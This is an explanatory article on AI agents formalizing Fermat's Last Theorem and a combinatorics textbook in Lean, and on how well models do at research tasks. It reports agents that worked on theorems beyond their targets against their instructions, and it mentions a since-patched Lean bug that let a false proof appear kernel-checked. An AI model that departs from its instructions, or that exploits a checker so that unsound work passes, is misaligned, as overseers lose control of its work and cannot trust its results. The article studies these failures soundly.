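Prove2Me marks a theorem as proved after checking its proof separately, using only the statements of the lemmas that the proof relies on. After the run, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as a single Lean project. An outside tool confirmed that the final statement was the intended one and ran the whole proof through Lean's kernel again. A second outside tool, a separate version of the kernel written in a different programming language, also accepted every part of the proof.

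A second kernel is useful because Lean itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that made a false proof of the same theorem look as if Lean had checked it.

Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. For Fermat's Last Theorem, only the one-line goal has to be stated correctly. The other statements are used only to prove it, so a lemma with an unintended meaning can't weaken the result.

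A proof can also pass the computer check while containing needless work. About two weeks after the run, Claude assessed its own proof and reported that roughly two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files matched a statement in another file word for word. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. The agents shared the statements in the graph but wrote each proof in isolation, so they proved many of the smaller lemmas repeatedly.

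### A textbook divided among 30,000 agents

Earlier in 2026, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to formalize a graduate algebraic combinatorics textbook of more than 500 pages (*Automatic Textbook Formalization*). The book supplied much of the division into subtasks, and the researchers set 340 of its theorems and definitions as the targets.

Sketcher agents translated each chapter's definitions and theorems into Lean and left the proofs blank for prover agents to fill in. One reviewer checked whether the statements in each contribution matched the book, and another judged the code. Maintainers worked through a shared list of problems that other agents had reported. In an earlier system, one agent wrote all the statements and started a prover for each, but this didn't work for anything longer than a simple paper or book chapter.

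| | Textbook | Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.5 | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Agents | About 30,000 | Dozens |
| Time | 7 days | 11 days |
| Lines of Lean | About 130,000 | About 13 million |
| Tokens written | 561 million | About 6 billion |
| Coordination | Shared files and a list of problems | Shared graph of statements |

The agent counts aren't directly comparable, because each textbook agent did one limited task and then stopped. A project of that size also doesn't require thousands of agents. Chen and colleagues report that six agents using newer models formalized a different textbook in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines.

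Only 3,490 of the 29,691 textbook agents with a recorded outcome had their work merged into the project. Technical faults stopped many of the others, but 4,668 reported that an unsolved problem elsewhere was blocking their task. The system simply put these tasks back in the queue. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest using a dependency graph to decide which tasks to start, much as the Fermat agents later did.

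The hardest part of the project was defining the Bender–Knuth involution, an operation on tables of numbers that the book describes over five pages. Agents wrote two separate definitions, each wrong in a different way. Provers then proved lemmas that happened to be true under the wrong definitions. When a lemma was false, they gave counterexamples but didn't trace the problem to the definitions. Lean accepted the completed proofs because they were correct for the definitions they used. This kind of mistake is more serious in a textbook than in the Fermat proof, because the definitions are part of what the textbook project is meant to deliver.

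Agents also took on needless subtasks by trying, against their instructions, to prove theorems that the book only cites or mentions. One was a formula for counting domino tilings, which led them to start developing a large body of theory that the targets didn't need. The researchers paused the run a few times to have other agents analyse what was blocking progress, and the success rate rose afterwards.

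### Research tasks without a checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. Epoch AI, a group that studies progress in AI, tested models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65%. Fable 5.1 is roughly as capable as the model that wrote the Fermat proof.

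In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported results for newer models in November. None of the six tested, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for Epoch's employees. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so reviewing their own drafts might not have helped much.

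Lean makes some of these weaknesses less harmful. If a model's first proof is wrong, Lean returns an error and the model has to try again, even if it had evaluated the proof as correct. But no program can verify a model's choice of key finding, because that choice requires judging what matters to a reader.

Besides having a checker, the Fermat agents differed in having a published strategy to follow, a goal fixed from the start, eleven days to work, and many other agents to review their statements. A better test of how much the checker contributed would be to give a similar team the same published proof to expand, but without access to Lean.
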